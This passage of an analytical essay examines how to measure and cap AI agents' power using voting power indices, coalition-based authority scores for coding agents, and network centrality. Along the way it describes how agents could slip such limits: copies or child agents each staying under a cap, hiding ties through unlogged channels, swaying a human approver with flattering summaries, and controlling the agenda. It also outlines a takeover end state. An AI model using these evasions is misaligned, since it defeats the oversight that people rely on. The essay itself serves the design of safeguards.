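Both classical indices include coalitions that nobody expects to see, such as alliances between bitter opponents. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) instead gives each coalition a cohesion score, for example a lower one the further apart its members are politically. A coalition's probability depends on this score raised to a power b. If b is 0, the score has no effect and the result is the classical index. The larger b is, the more the index concentrates on cohesive groups.

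They apply the method to the German parliament elected in February 2025. The conservative CDU/CSU has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.400. The far-right AfD and the social democratic SPD each have 0.233, although the AfD has 152 seats and the SPD has 120. If every other party refuses to ally with the AfD, its index falls to 0, while the CDU/CSU's rises to 0.522 and the SPD's to 0.304.

This describes bargaining over a government better than the classical index does, but it would make a poor ceiling on an agent's power. If the CDU/CSU and the AfD voted the same way on a bill, their 360 of the 629 seats would pass it, whatever the parties had promised. Likewise, even if all the co-operative's committee members declared that they would never make a deal with the secretary, the secretary's 30 proxies would still count in the assembly. Somebody would also have to supply the cohesion scores. The secretary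 carries the members' messages, so it could affect how well they get on, or appear to.

### Tests in elections and chat rooms

Evidence from elections and evidence from laboratories disagree on whether the indices describe real voting. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that votes are like coin tosses. If it were true, large elections would be extremely close, with a typical gap between two parties of about a tenth of a percentage point among a million voters. The chance that one vote decides an election with n voters would fall in proportion to 1/√n.

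They plotted the winning margin against the number of voters, n, for every state in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, excluding the District of Columbia, and found the power of n that best fitted the margins. The coin-tossing model predicts an exponent of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16. They did the same for elections to state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments, and each time the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. They conclude that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as n to the power −0.9, which is close to 1/n.

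The explanation is that a recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole region or country, so a large electorate doesn't average out to an even split. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the shifts from the data by adjusting each year's results so that the national vote was tied and then assigning congressional districts to states at random. In these artificial elections the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what coin-tossing predicts.

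The choice between the square-root rule and an exponent of −0.9 matters when a limit covers bodies of different sizes. Suppose an agent has one vote in a co-operative of 200 members and another in a federation of 20,000. Under the square-root rule, its federation vote is a tenth as likely to be decisive as its co-operative vote. With an exponent of −0.9, it is about one sixty-third as likely. A cap based on the Banzhaf index would count the federation vote far too heavily relative to the co-operative vote.

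The test doesn't apply to the Shapley–Shubik index, which Gelman and colleagues exclude from their "standard" indices because it concerns how voters divide the spoils. That index gives each of n equal voters exactly 1/n, which is close to the pattern they found, but a vote's chance of deciding can be proportional to 1/n without equalling it. For example, if residents' shared probability of voting yes is centred on 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, one vote's chance of deciding is about 8/n for large n.

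Defenders of the Banzhaf index reply that it is meant to describe a constitution, not to predict elections. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every combination of votes counts equally because each voter has a right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes equally. They seem to be right about the design of parliaments, since a rule for sharing out seats should fit the way people vote. But a cap should hold when a vote turns out to be close, so assuming that votes are closer than they are errs on the safe side within any one body.

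The assumption of independence has another problem in the co-operative, because the secretary writes to everyone. One persuasive letter could shift all the residents in the same direction, much as a recession shifts voters. The vote would then be less close, and the secretary's proxies would be less likely to decide it. The index would overstate the power of the proxies and leave out the power of the letter.

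The laboratory evidence is more favourable to voting power indices. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* (Geller, Mustard and Shahwan, 2004) reports an experiment in which people bargained in supervised online chat rooms, a setting meant to remove every political force except the trading of votes. Two standard indices reflected the power that participants' blocks of votes gave them, whereas other indices and the simple proportion of votes held did not. *Focused power* (2013), by the same researchers, describes groups of six people with unequal numbers of votes who divided a fixed sum of money by majority rule, with their earnings used as the measure of their power.

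The two results are compatible because the chat-room result concerns who gets the money when a few people bargain, while the election result concerns how often one vote among thousands decides. Preferences matter even in small groups, though. Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) ran an experiment that extended the work of Montero and her colleagues and found that small changes in players' preferences led to statistically significant differences in their shares. An index calculated from the voting rule alone can't reflect such changes.

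### The index in court

American courts have had to decide whether to rely on these calculations. After the New York case *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), counties in the state used the index to assess boards whose members cast different numbers of votes. In *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984), the League argued before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, that the voting weights of Nassau County's six supervisors violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

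The best-known ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The Board of Estimate controlled the city's contracts, land use and much of its budget. The mayor, the comptroller and the president of the city council had two votes each on most matters, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one each. Residents of Brooklyn, the most populous borough, sued because Staten Island had as many votes as Brooklyn.

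The city defended the board with the Banzhaf index. A measure needed six of the 11 votes to pass. A borough president is pivotal if the other members in favour have exactly five votes, which happens in 24 of 128 combinations. A citywide member is pivotal if the others in favour have four or five, which happens in 52 of 128. The city's figures were twice as high, at 48 and 104, and totalled 552 for all eight members. That gave each borough president 8.7 per cent of the power and each citywide member 18.8 per cent, close to their shares of the votes.

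The method calculates each citizen's power by dividing their member's power by the square root of the population represented. By this measure, the largest deviation from equal power was 30.8 per cent on matters outside the budget. The lower courts had compared population per representative and found a deviation of 132.9 per cent. The Supreme Court also counted the citywide members, arrived at 78 per cent, and held the board unconstitutional.

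The Court declined to use the index. It quoted its opinion in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971) that the method "remains a theoretical one", since it takes no account of party, race or past voting. It also held that the right to vote is valuable in itself. A citizen who elects one representative is shortchanged if people in a neighbouring district of equal population elect two, and this is clear without calculating her chance of deciding an election.

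Fifteen years later, the election data supported the Court's first reason. The weakest step in the city's argument was the square root, which assumes that citizens' votes are like independent coin tosses. The figures of 8.7 and 18.8 per cent for the board members don't depend on that step. The Court was deciding whether citizens had an equal voice, so its ruling doesn't settle whether a private body may use the index to limit an agent that has no right to an equal voice.

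### A ceiling that never runs down

For votes, an index meets several of the requirements that M failed. The co-operative can calculate it before the secretary casts any proxies, without a trial, a survey or a model of the residents. Anyone with the voting rule and the list of voters will get the same answer. The index also counts power that the secretary doesn't use, so 30 proxies give the same result whether it votes them every month or never.

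The index can't serve as a budget by itself, because casting a vote doesn't lower it. It works naturally as a cap on how many votes an agent holds. With a limit of 0.3 on the Banzhaf index, for example, the secretary could hold five proxies in a full assembly of 200 but not ten.

The co-operative could give the secretary a yearly budget of decisions and deduct the index each time it votes. A secretary with ten proxies would use 0.53 per motion, so with a budget of three it could vote on five motions but not a sixth. The total deducted would estimate how many results the secretary could have changed. As with M, the co-operative would still have to weight motions by importance.

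Several copies of an agent that vote together could still get around the ceiling by each staying under it. The normalised shares always add up to one, so an agent's share can fall because somebody else gains votes, even if the agent gives up nothing.

The index also depends on a complete list of everyone who can stop or pass a decision, and the formal rules may not provide one. The payments rule left out a software check that held half the power. Napel reports that some scholars have called for a moratorium on studies using these indices, because simple indices ignore procedures and strategy, such as who makes the proposals. In the choice of a roofer, the secretary had no vote and an index of zero, but it could pick the winner by setting the order of the votes.

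## Coalition measures applied to AI agents

A power index depends on an accurate list of the people and programs that can pass or stop a decision. That list is hard to write for software because the name of a setting may not match what the program can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from things that might happen on a computer system, such as someone deleting a file outside the project folder, and works out which participants could together cause each one. The paper tests this method on three coding agents, AI agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode.

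The participants are the human user, the AI assistant that does the work, and in some settings a second AI model that reviews the assistant's requests. As in voting, a coalition is minimal if it needs all its members. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can pay the client. If the handler can use the payment system directly, the handler alone is a minimal coalition. If a separate reviewer must approve the payment, the minimal coalition is the handler and the reviewer.

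### 318 outcomes alone, 279 with approval

The list has 599 outcomes, such as reading private files, granting people access, deploying software and changing business records. Each is a finished result, regardless of which tool produces it. For example, replacing a password counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

Chen and colleagues calculate three numbers from the minimal coalitions. *System authority* is the share of listed outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about. *Authority separation* is the average size of the smallest coalition for each achievable outcome. *Principal authority* is the average score of one participant, or "principal", over all listed outcomes. The score for an outcome is 1/k, where k is the size of its smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant, or 0 if there is no such coalition.

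Codex has three settings. Under Ask, the user approves some of the assistant's requests, and under Auto a reviewing model does so. Under Full Access, nobody does. With Ask, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 more with the user's approval, while two are out of reach. System authority is 597/599, or 0.997, and authority separation is (318 + 2 × 279)/597, or 1.467. The assistant's own score is

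(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

The user scores (279/2)/599, or 0.233. With Full Access, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so it scores 1.000. Full Access adds only two outcomes. Its main effect is that the assistant no longer needs the user for 279 outcomes.

The table covers all 13 settings that Chen and colleagues examined. Settings with identical results share a row. "Review" means that a second model checks the assistant's requests.

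| Setting | Outcomes within reach | Authority separation | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default with review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with review | 552 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
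| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo with review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan with review | 76 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

Two of the programs have a mode called Plan. In Gemini CLI, it cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. In OpenCode, it leaves the same 537 outcomes reachable as the ordinary Build mode, and the assistant can bring about each of them alone. Anyone limiting an agent by choosing a mode would need a measurement like this one to know the mode's effect.

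The figures apply to particular versions of the programs and are accurate only if the researchers found every route to each outcome. If they missed one, the true system authority may be higher than they report and the true separation lower, so the system could look safer than it is. An individual score could be too high or too low.

### Why the scores are not shares

Shapley and Shubik's index divides a fixed total among the voters. Chen and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it, on the grounds that different routes to an outcome are different ways of exercising authority and don't have to share a fixed amount. For example, if the co-operative gives a second resident a key to the boiler room, the first resident can still open the door. Suppose participant A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can bring it about together. Shapley's formula gives A 2/3 and the other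 two 1/6 each. Principal authority gives A 1 and the other two 1/2 each, which adds up to 2.

They also reject averaging over a participant's routes. If B can act with one partner and then becomes part of a necessary group of three as well, averaging would lower B's score from 1/2 to 5/12, although B has lost nothing. Averaging would also require knowing how often each route arises, which can't be determined from a program's settings.

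This choice matters most for child agents, the extra assistants that an agent launches to help with its work. In Codex, eligible child agents inherit their parent's permissions, so each scores the same as the parent, 0.764 under Ask and 1.000 under Full Access. The parent's score doesn't change. In OpenCode, a child agent called Explore, which looks through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main assistant. Some programs don't pass on permissions automatically. In Gemini CLI, a child agent called Investigator scores at most 0.115, and one that answers questions about the program scores 0.

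If the scores were shares of a fixed total, an agent could lower its own score by starting more child agents. Ten agents that could each pay an invoice alone would each have a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/10. M would do worse and give each of them 0, as it did for the two agents advising the resident in flat 14. A measure used to set a ceiling should give each of the ten agents 1. But a ceiling on each agent's score doesn't limit the number of agents, and a hundred agents under the ceiling can send far more letters than one.

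### A list for the secretary

The co-operative could write a list of its own. Suppose it has ten outcomes. The secretary alone can send a circular, publish the agenda, book a repair and read residents' letters. With the chair's approval it can also pay a contractor, change the register of residents, move the date of the assembly and publish the accounts. Signing a loan agreement takes the secretary, the chair and the treasurer, and the secretary has no part in changing the co-operative's rules. Its score is

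(4 + 4/2 + 1/3)/10 = 0.63.

The committee can work this out before the secretary acts, but a ceiling on the average would be a poor safeguard. If the committee lets the secretary sign loans alone but requires it to get the chair's approval for circulars and repairs, three outcomes now need only the secretary and six need both. The score falls to (3 + 6/2)/10 = 0.60, although the secretary can now borrow money in the residents' name. The committee could also halve the score by adding ten outcomes that the secretary can't bring about.

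Chen and colleagues weight all outcomes equally as a convention for comparing systems, and they allow other weights. Heavier weights for loans would make the swap less attractive, but someone would have to choose them. I think the coalitions are more useful to the committee than the average. For each serious outcome, the committee could list the people who must take part, then check that no smaller coalition can bring the outcome about.

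Persuasion doesn't affect the score. Suppose the secretary sends the chair a flattering summary of every invoice and request, and the chair approves them all without reading further. The secretary then controls, in practice, the four outcomes that need the chair's approval. Counting them as the secretary's would give (8 + 1/3)/10 = 0.83, but the official score is still 0.63. Chen and colleagues give every reviewer full weight, however careless, and note that human approvers accept most permission prompts. They supplied the approvals themselves in their experiments, so the results show whether the program needs an approval, not how a user would decide.

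Adding more outcomes to the list wouldn't solve this. Suppose the co-operative adds "the resident in flat 14 signs a heating contract". She can sign without the secretary, so she is the only member of the minimal coalition and the secretary scores 0, however persuasive its letter was. A ceiling on these scores therefore limits only an agent's permissions to bring about listed outcomes, not what it can persuade people to do or its effect on unlisted outcomes.

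Like a voting power index, the score works as a ceiling, not a running total. The co-operative could turn it into a budget by deducting 1 for each listed action that the secretary takes alone, 1/2 for each that also needs the chair, and 1/3 for a loan. It would know these deductions in advance and could add them up. But a single circular would then use three times as much of the budget as a loan.

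### How many of them must be people

The scores also don't distinguish people from programs. In Gemini CLI's Default setting, the user has to confirm 473 of the 552 outcomes within reach, and the assistant scores 0.527. In the Yolo setting with review, the user confirms seven, a second model checks nearly everything, and the assistant scores 0.468. A ceiling of 0.5 would forbid the first setting and allow the second.

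In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe how people could lose control of collective decisions to AI. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

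They describe three routes by which people lose decision power, and the co-operative's committee of seven can illustrate each. Any four of the seven residents can pass a motion, which makes 35 minimal coalitions. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If three members leave and nobody replaces them because the secretary does the work, three votes are enough to pass a motion, and only four minimal coalitions remain. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI agents become members of the deciding groups. In *AI agenda control*, they shape the options that people choose from, as the secretary did with the roofers. The coalitions of committee members would stay the same, so counting seats wouldn't reveal the agents' influence.

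AI enfranchisement is the easiest to count. The table shows how many people the 35 coalitions of four contain as agents take over seats.

| Seats held by AI agents | No people | One person | Two or more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 31 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. The number would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. If the committee required two people in every winning coalition, only the coalitions in the last column could pass a motion.

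Such a minimum limits what the agents can pass but not what they can block. With four agents on the committee, the three residents can't reach four votes without an agent's vote. With five agents, a minimum of two people gives each of the two remaining residents a veto. The co-operative would also have to cap the number of seats agents hold, or decide some matters by the residents' votes alone.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Taken literally, that includes a committee of seven residents who settle every question unanimously, because nothing passes without all seven. The end state is alarming when the coalition consists of AI agents, so the co-operative has to look at who is in it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might not recover from this state. The AI systems would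 have to choose to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly.

Because each step towards the end state may be reasonable by itself, Boudreaux cares most about trends. He suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. A falling override rate could mean that the chair has stopped reading the secretary's summaries or that the summaries have improved, so the co-operative would need to check some summaries to find out. As of his June 2026 interview, he and his colleagues were still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to new AI systems.

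### Agents that already vote

Some online organisations already let members delegate their votes to AI agents. Many are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own, and can delegate their voting power while keeping the tokens.

DeGov, which provides voting software for DAOs, offers an AI delegate. After a member delegates to it, the agent analyses the discussion of each proposal and votes before the deadline. It always appears first in the list of delegates, which may help it attract votes. A forum post, *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, lists ENS DAO as a live user. Realms, which provides voting software on the Solana blockchain, publishes the code for delegating votes to an agent's digital wallet.

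In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, a developer named Karim applied for delegated votes on the Polkadot network for MAGI-V0, an AI system that he would operate. He called it a social experiment. *Cybergov V0*, a technical account of the system, reports that the application succeeded and argues that current AI shouldn't govern alone.

Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board in October 2025. By January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven questions, and had voted in favour of almost everything, as had the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's Kazakh news report *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Later that month, the country's financial regulator stated that only a natural person can be a director, the Russian news agency TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ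 управленцем АО*.

SKAI's record is consistent with it having no influence on the board, with other members following it, or with those members agreeing anyway. An index calculated from the board's rules would be the same in all three cases. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voter, ran it on more than 3,000 real DAO proposals in a simulation, and compared its decisions with human voters' decisions. A close match would show that the agent votes as people do but, like the chameleon's perfect record in the Senate, wouldn't show that it had changed any outcome.

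AI agents would join decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in which a few voters already hold most of the power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) finds that the ten largest token holders have more than half of the voting power in 39 of the DAOs it examines (81.3 per cent), and that delegation concentrates votes in a few wallets. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes keeping AI agents' voting power below a set fraction of the total and reports that no current DAO enforces such a limit.

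Low turnout could defeat that limit, as it could in the co-operative's assembly. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a study in which participation averaged 6.3 per cent. If 6.3 per cent of all votes are cast, an agent that always votes needs only 3.2 per cent of the total to outvote everyone else combined. A ceiling of 5 per cent would allow that, unless the DAO also required a minimum turnout.

### Three copies on a board of nine

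Suppose a board of nine decides by majority, so a motion needs five votes. An AI agent with one seat has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/9, or 0.11, like every other member. If copies of the agent hold three seats, their indices, calculated separately, add up to 3/9, or 0.33.

But three copies that always vote alike act as one voter with three votes, facing six others. If members arrive in random order, anywhere from zero to six others arrive before that voter, and each of these seven positions is equally likely. Its three votes bring the total to five or more if two, three or four others have already arrived. It is therefore pivotal in three of the seven positions, and its index is 3/7, or 0.43.

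| Copies on the board | Separate Shapley–Shubik readings, added up | Shapley–Shubik index as one voter | Banzhaf index as one voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Banzhaf column also shows that a limit on each agent does little to limit a group of agents. Three copies with an index of 0.27 each would all pass a limit of 0.3, but together they decide 78 per cent of the possible votes. The sum of their Banzhaf indices, 0.82, slightly overstates their combined power, and the sum of their Shapley–Shubik indices understates it, so the board has to calculate the index for the group as a whole.

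Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how a voting bloc affects the members outside it. On a board of nine, a bloc of three lowers the Banzhaf index of each of the other six members from 0.273 to 0.156. Those six can respond by forming blocs of their own. If the board ends up with three blocs of three, each of which first settles its position by an internal majority, every member has an index of 0.25, which is lower than if nobody had formed a bloc.

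Members of Gelman's blocs can disagree before they vote together, so each member of a single bloc of three has an index of 0.391. Identical copies of an AI agent with the same instructions may never disagree, in which case whoever writes the instructions has the bloc's full index of 0.78.

The principal authority score wouldn't detect the problem. On this board everyone's smallest minimal coalition has five members, so everyone scores 1/5, whether or not some members are copies. If we count the three copies as one participant, they can pass a motion with two other members, so every participant scores 1/3. This raises the scores of the members outside the bloc, although both indices show that they lost power. The score suits permissions, where the question is who can act without whom, but for a vote the board should use an index.

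Agents with different owners can vote alike. Investment advisers vote on behalf of shareholders at many companies, and Brian Daly, a U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) official, said in January 2026 that they can use AI to help them decide. He added that AI shouldn't replace human judgement, and that he was speaking only for himself. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* contrasts his view with that of former SEC chair Gary Gensler, who often warned of the risks of too many firms relying on AI providers that use the same underlying data.

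To find out whether several agents act as one voter, the board could give them the same past motions and compare their votes. It should use motions that divided the human members, because everybody agrees on easy ones. Until then, it would be safer to count agents built on the same model as one voter, which at worst overstates their power.

Authority separation doesn't measure whether a reviewer is independent of the assistant. Codex Ask and Codex Auto both have an authority separation of 1.467, although a person gives the approvals in Codex Ask and a model gives them in Codex Auto. If the reviewing model always agreed with the assistant, counting the two as one participant would raise the assistant's score from 0.764 to 0.997.

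## Network centrality: power read from position

A committee's rules determine which members can settle a decision together, but not who hears from whom beforehand. Social network researchers try to measure the power that comes from a person's position among other people. The co-operative's secretary, for example, may have power from carrying the committee's messages.

A network is a set of people or agents and the ties between them. The researcher chooses what counts as a tie, such as having exchanged a message in the past month. Centrality is a number describing a person's or agent's position in the network. In the formulas below, R_ij is 1 if i and j have a tie and 0 if they don't, and n is the number of people or agents in the network.

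Suppose five committee members communicate only along the line a–b–c–d–e, so a hears only from b, b hears from a and c, and so on.

### The middle of the line

Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, reduced earlier measures of centrality to three basic ideas. *Degree* is the number of ties a person has. In the line, b, c and d have a degree of 2, and a and e have a degree of 1.

*Closeness* describes how few steps a person is from everyone else. If d(i, j) is the number of ties on the shortest route from i to j, then

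closeness of i = (n − 1) / Σ d(i, j),

where the sum runs over all the other people. The distances from c are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 6, so its closeness is 4/6, or 0.67. For b it is 4/7, or 0.57, and for a it is 4/10.

*Betweenness* counts the pairs of other people who depend on someone to reach each other:

betweenness of i = Σ (shortest routes from j to k that pass through i) / (all shortest routes from j to k),

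summed over every pair j and k that doesn't include i. In the line, c lies between a and d, a and e, b and d, and b and e, so its betweenness is 4. The betweenness of b is 3, because it separates a from the three others, and d's is also 3. The ends have 0.

The centre of a star scores highest on all three measures, as *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* points out. The co-operative's committee is a star if its seven members communicate only through the secretary. The secretary then lies between all 21 pairs of members and has a betweenness of 21, while every member has 0. Freeman, quoted by White and Borgatti (1994), thought this mattered because the person in between "can distort or falsify any information passing through him".

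Degree treats all contacts alike. *Eigenvector centrality* gives more credit for contacts who are themselves central, so each person's score is proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores:

λe_i = Σ R_ij e_j.

The constant λ is the largest value for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros. For the line, λ is 1.73 and the scores are 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5.

This method fails for some networks whose ties run in one direction, such as a record of who replies to whom. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, warn against using it where nobody chooses some of the positions. A person to whom nobody replies scores zero, and so adds nothing to the people they reply to. Two related measures avoid the problem by giving everyone something to start with. The statistician Leo Katz's measure, from 1953, counts all the routes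 that start from a person, including ones that double back, and multiplies each route of k steps by β^k, where β is a fraction, so that long routes count for less. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, divides each person's score among the people they point to:

PageRank of i = (1 − q)/n + q × Σ (PageRank of j) / (number of people j points to),

where the sum runs over everyone who points to i, and q is usually 0.85.

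| Measure | a and e | b and d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closeness | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Eigenvector | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Katz, with β = 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| PageRank | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.239 |

PageRank scores b and d slightly higher than c. Each end has only one contact, so a passes its whole share to b, while c receives only half of b's share and half of d's.

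### What travels along the ties

The measures differ because each assumes a different way that things travel through a network. *Centrality and Network Flow* (Borgatti, 2005) classifies flows by the route they take and by how they spread. Something may take only the shortest route, or it may wander and even return to people it has already reached. It may be copied to all of a person's contacts at once, copied to one contact at a time, or handed over so that the giver no longer has it. A measure gives the wrong answer when it is used on a kind of flow it wasn't designed for.

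The right centrality measure depends on how something travels through the network. A spare key to the boiler room changes hands, a rumour spreads as copies from one contact to the next, and a circular from the secretary reaches everyone at once. Betweenness suits a message sent to a particular person by the most direct route, such as a question from the treasurer that the secretary relays to the chair. It doesn't suit the rumour, which has no destination, or the circular, which needs no relay. The co-operative can calculate every measure from the same log, but it would have to know what each message was for to tell which one applies.

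Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, made the assumption adjustable. In his formula,

c_i = Σ (α + β c_j) R_ij,

α only sets the scale, and β determines how much a contact's own score matters. If β is 0, the score is proportional to degree. As β rises towards 1/λ, which is 0.58 for the line, the ranking approaches eigenvector centrality.

A positive β can stand for the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. With α = 1, the score is then the expected number of messages that a person sets off, directly or through others. If β is 0.5, c's score is 16, although there are only four other people in the line, because the total includes messages to people who have already heard the news. So the co-operative can't tell from the score how many people heard the news or believed it.

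Bonacich illustrates the effect of β with a hierarchy in which A manages B, and B manages C and D. A scores 1 + 2β and B scores 2, so A ranks above B only if β is more than a half. This answers an old complaint that Katz's measure would place the head of the secretarial pool above the president. β should be high in a formal organisation, where orders travel down several levels, and close to zero where people influence only those they deal with directly.

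### Bargaining from the middle

β can also be negative. In 1983, the sociologists Karen Cook and Richard Emerson and two colleagues reported experiments in which the most central people did not get the best deals. One of their networks was the same line of five. In each round, neighbours could negotiate over how to divide 24 points, but each person could close only one deal. Some other pairs could divide 8 points, and both Bonacich and Cook's team left these less profitable ties out when they calculated centrality.

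The positions next to the ends did best. Using the committee's labels, b and d earned an average of 13.97 of the 24 points when they dealt with c, who got 10.03, and 15.43 when they dealt with a or e, who got 8.57. Simulations of the same line gave b and d 16.96 and 17.94 points. In simulations of networks with 7, 10 and 13 people, the corresponding positions earned between 15.21 and 20.00 points, always more than their partners.

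Five people can close at most two deals in a round, so somebody is always left out. Since a, c and e can deal only with b or d, three people are competing for two partners. The two contacts that make c central are of little use to c, because b and d can each deal instead with someone who has no other possible partner.

Bonacich's measure reproduces this pattern when β is negative, because a contact's high score then lowers one's own. The table uses α = 1.

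| β | a and e | b and d | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.85 | 3.38 | 3.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At −0.25, the order fully matches the experiment. Cook's team had expected c to be as weak as a and e, but b and d earned less from c than from a or e in the experiment and in all the simulations.

Bonacich's measure doesn't fit the experiments perfectly. In the seven-person network, the scores stayed the same whatever the value of β. He got the right ranking only after changing the ties so that the people at the edge added to their neighbours' scores but received nothing in return. He admits this was an ad hoc solution. He also chose the sign of β knowing how the experiments had turned out. In *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, Rodan finds little guidance in the literature on choosing β.

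Such reversals may also be rarer than the published experiments suggest. *Exchange Networks* (2003) applied two theories of bargaining to all 142,660 networks of up to nine people in which each person can close one deal. The theories predicted strong differences in power in 4 per cent of these networks, compared with 43 per cent of the 51 networks researchers had studied. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their position less when they exchange favours without agreeing terms. Its laboratory results supported the reasoning but only some of the specific predictions.

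The experiments matter for a cap on AI agents because some agents will negotiate purchases. A regulator that limited each agent in such a line to a betweenness of 3 would stop the agent at c but permit the one at b, which gets the better deals. The same cap would make sense in a committee that only passes on news. Bonacich notes that in laboratory groups where people could communicate only along set channels, the most central person usually became the leader.

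### Ties missing from the log

All of these scores depend on a complete record of the ties. Suppose a and e talk every morning, but the log contains only written messages. The line is actually a ring, in which everyone has a degree of 2 and a betweenness of 1. Betweenness computed from the log is 4 for c, 3 for b and d, and 0 for a and e. One missing tie makes all five values wrong, and c's is four times its true value. Degree is affected less, since only a's and e's are wrong, each too low by 1.

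A missing tie can also hide a central position. If c and d switch to the telephone, the log shows two separate groups, a–b–c and d–e, and c's betweenness falls from 4 to 0, even though c still connects them. An agent in c's position could lower its score this way on purpose if it had a channel that the log didn't cover.

Bonacich warns that his measure leaves out ties to people outside the system, the quality of the information, and differences in rights and duties. He and William Roy had found that American railroads central in the network of shared directors around 1900 were not especially important, because power lay in separate communities of interest. The powerful firms were at the centres of those communities, and the firms that linked the communities were peripheral to each.

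### Does the central agent get its way?

The operator of a group of AI agents usually knows every tie between them, because the agents communicate through channels the operator has set up. This makes it easier to test whether an agent's position in the network predicts whether its opinion prevails.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested a model from the 1970s by the statistician Morris DeGroot. In this model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its contacts' opinions. The group then agrees on

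final opinion = Σ π_i × (starting opinion of i),

where π_i is a version of eigenvector centrality that takes account of how much weight agents give one another. If the model were right, the co-operative could work out each agent's share of the final decision from the network alone.

In the experiments, 20 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, exchanged messages for 80 rounds about topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent started for, against or neutral, and was instructed to give its own opinion a weight of 60 or 80 per cent and divide the rest equally among its contacts. Another language model scored the messages. The agents generally came to agree, but DeGroot's formula correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral only 32 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing (33 per cent).

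The subject affected the agents' final opinions more than their starting opinions did. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay that way. On veganism, the agents leaned in favour. Yazici and colleagues suggest that these leanings come from the model's training. The network did predict how fast the agents agreed, and the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the theory. But most of the networks were random, with no deliberate hubs, so the experiment tests averaging better than it tests the power of a very central agent.

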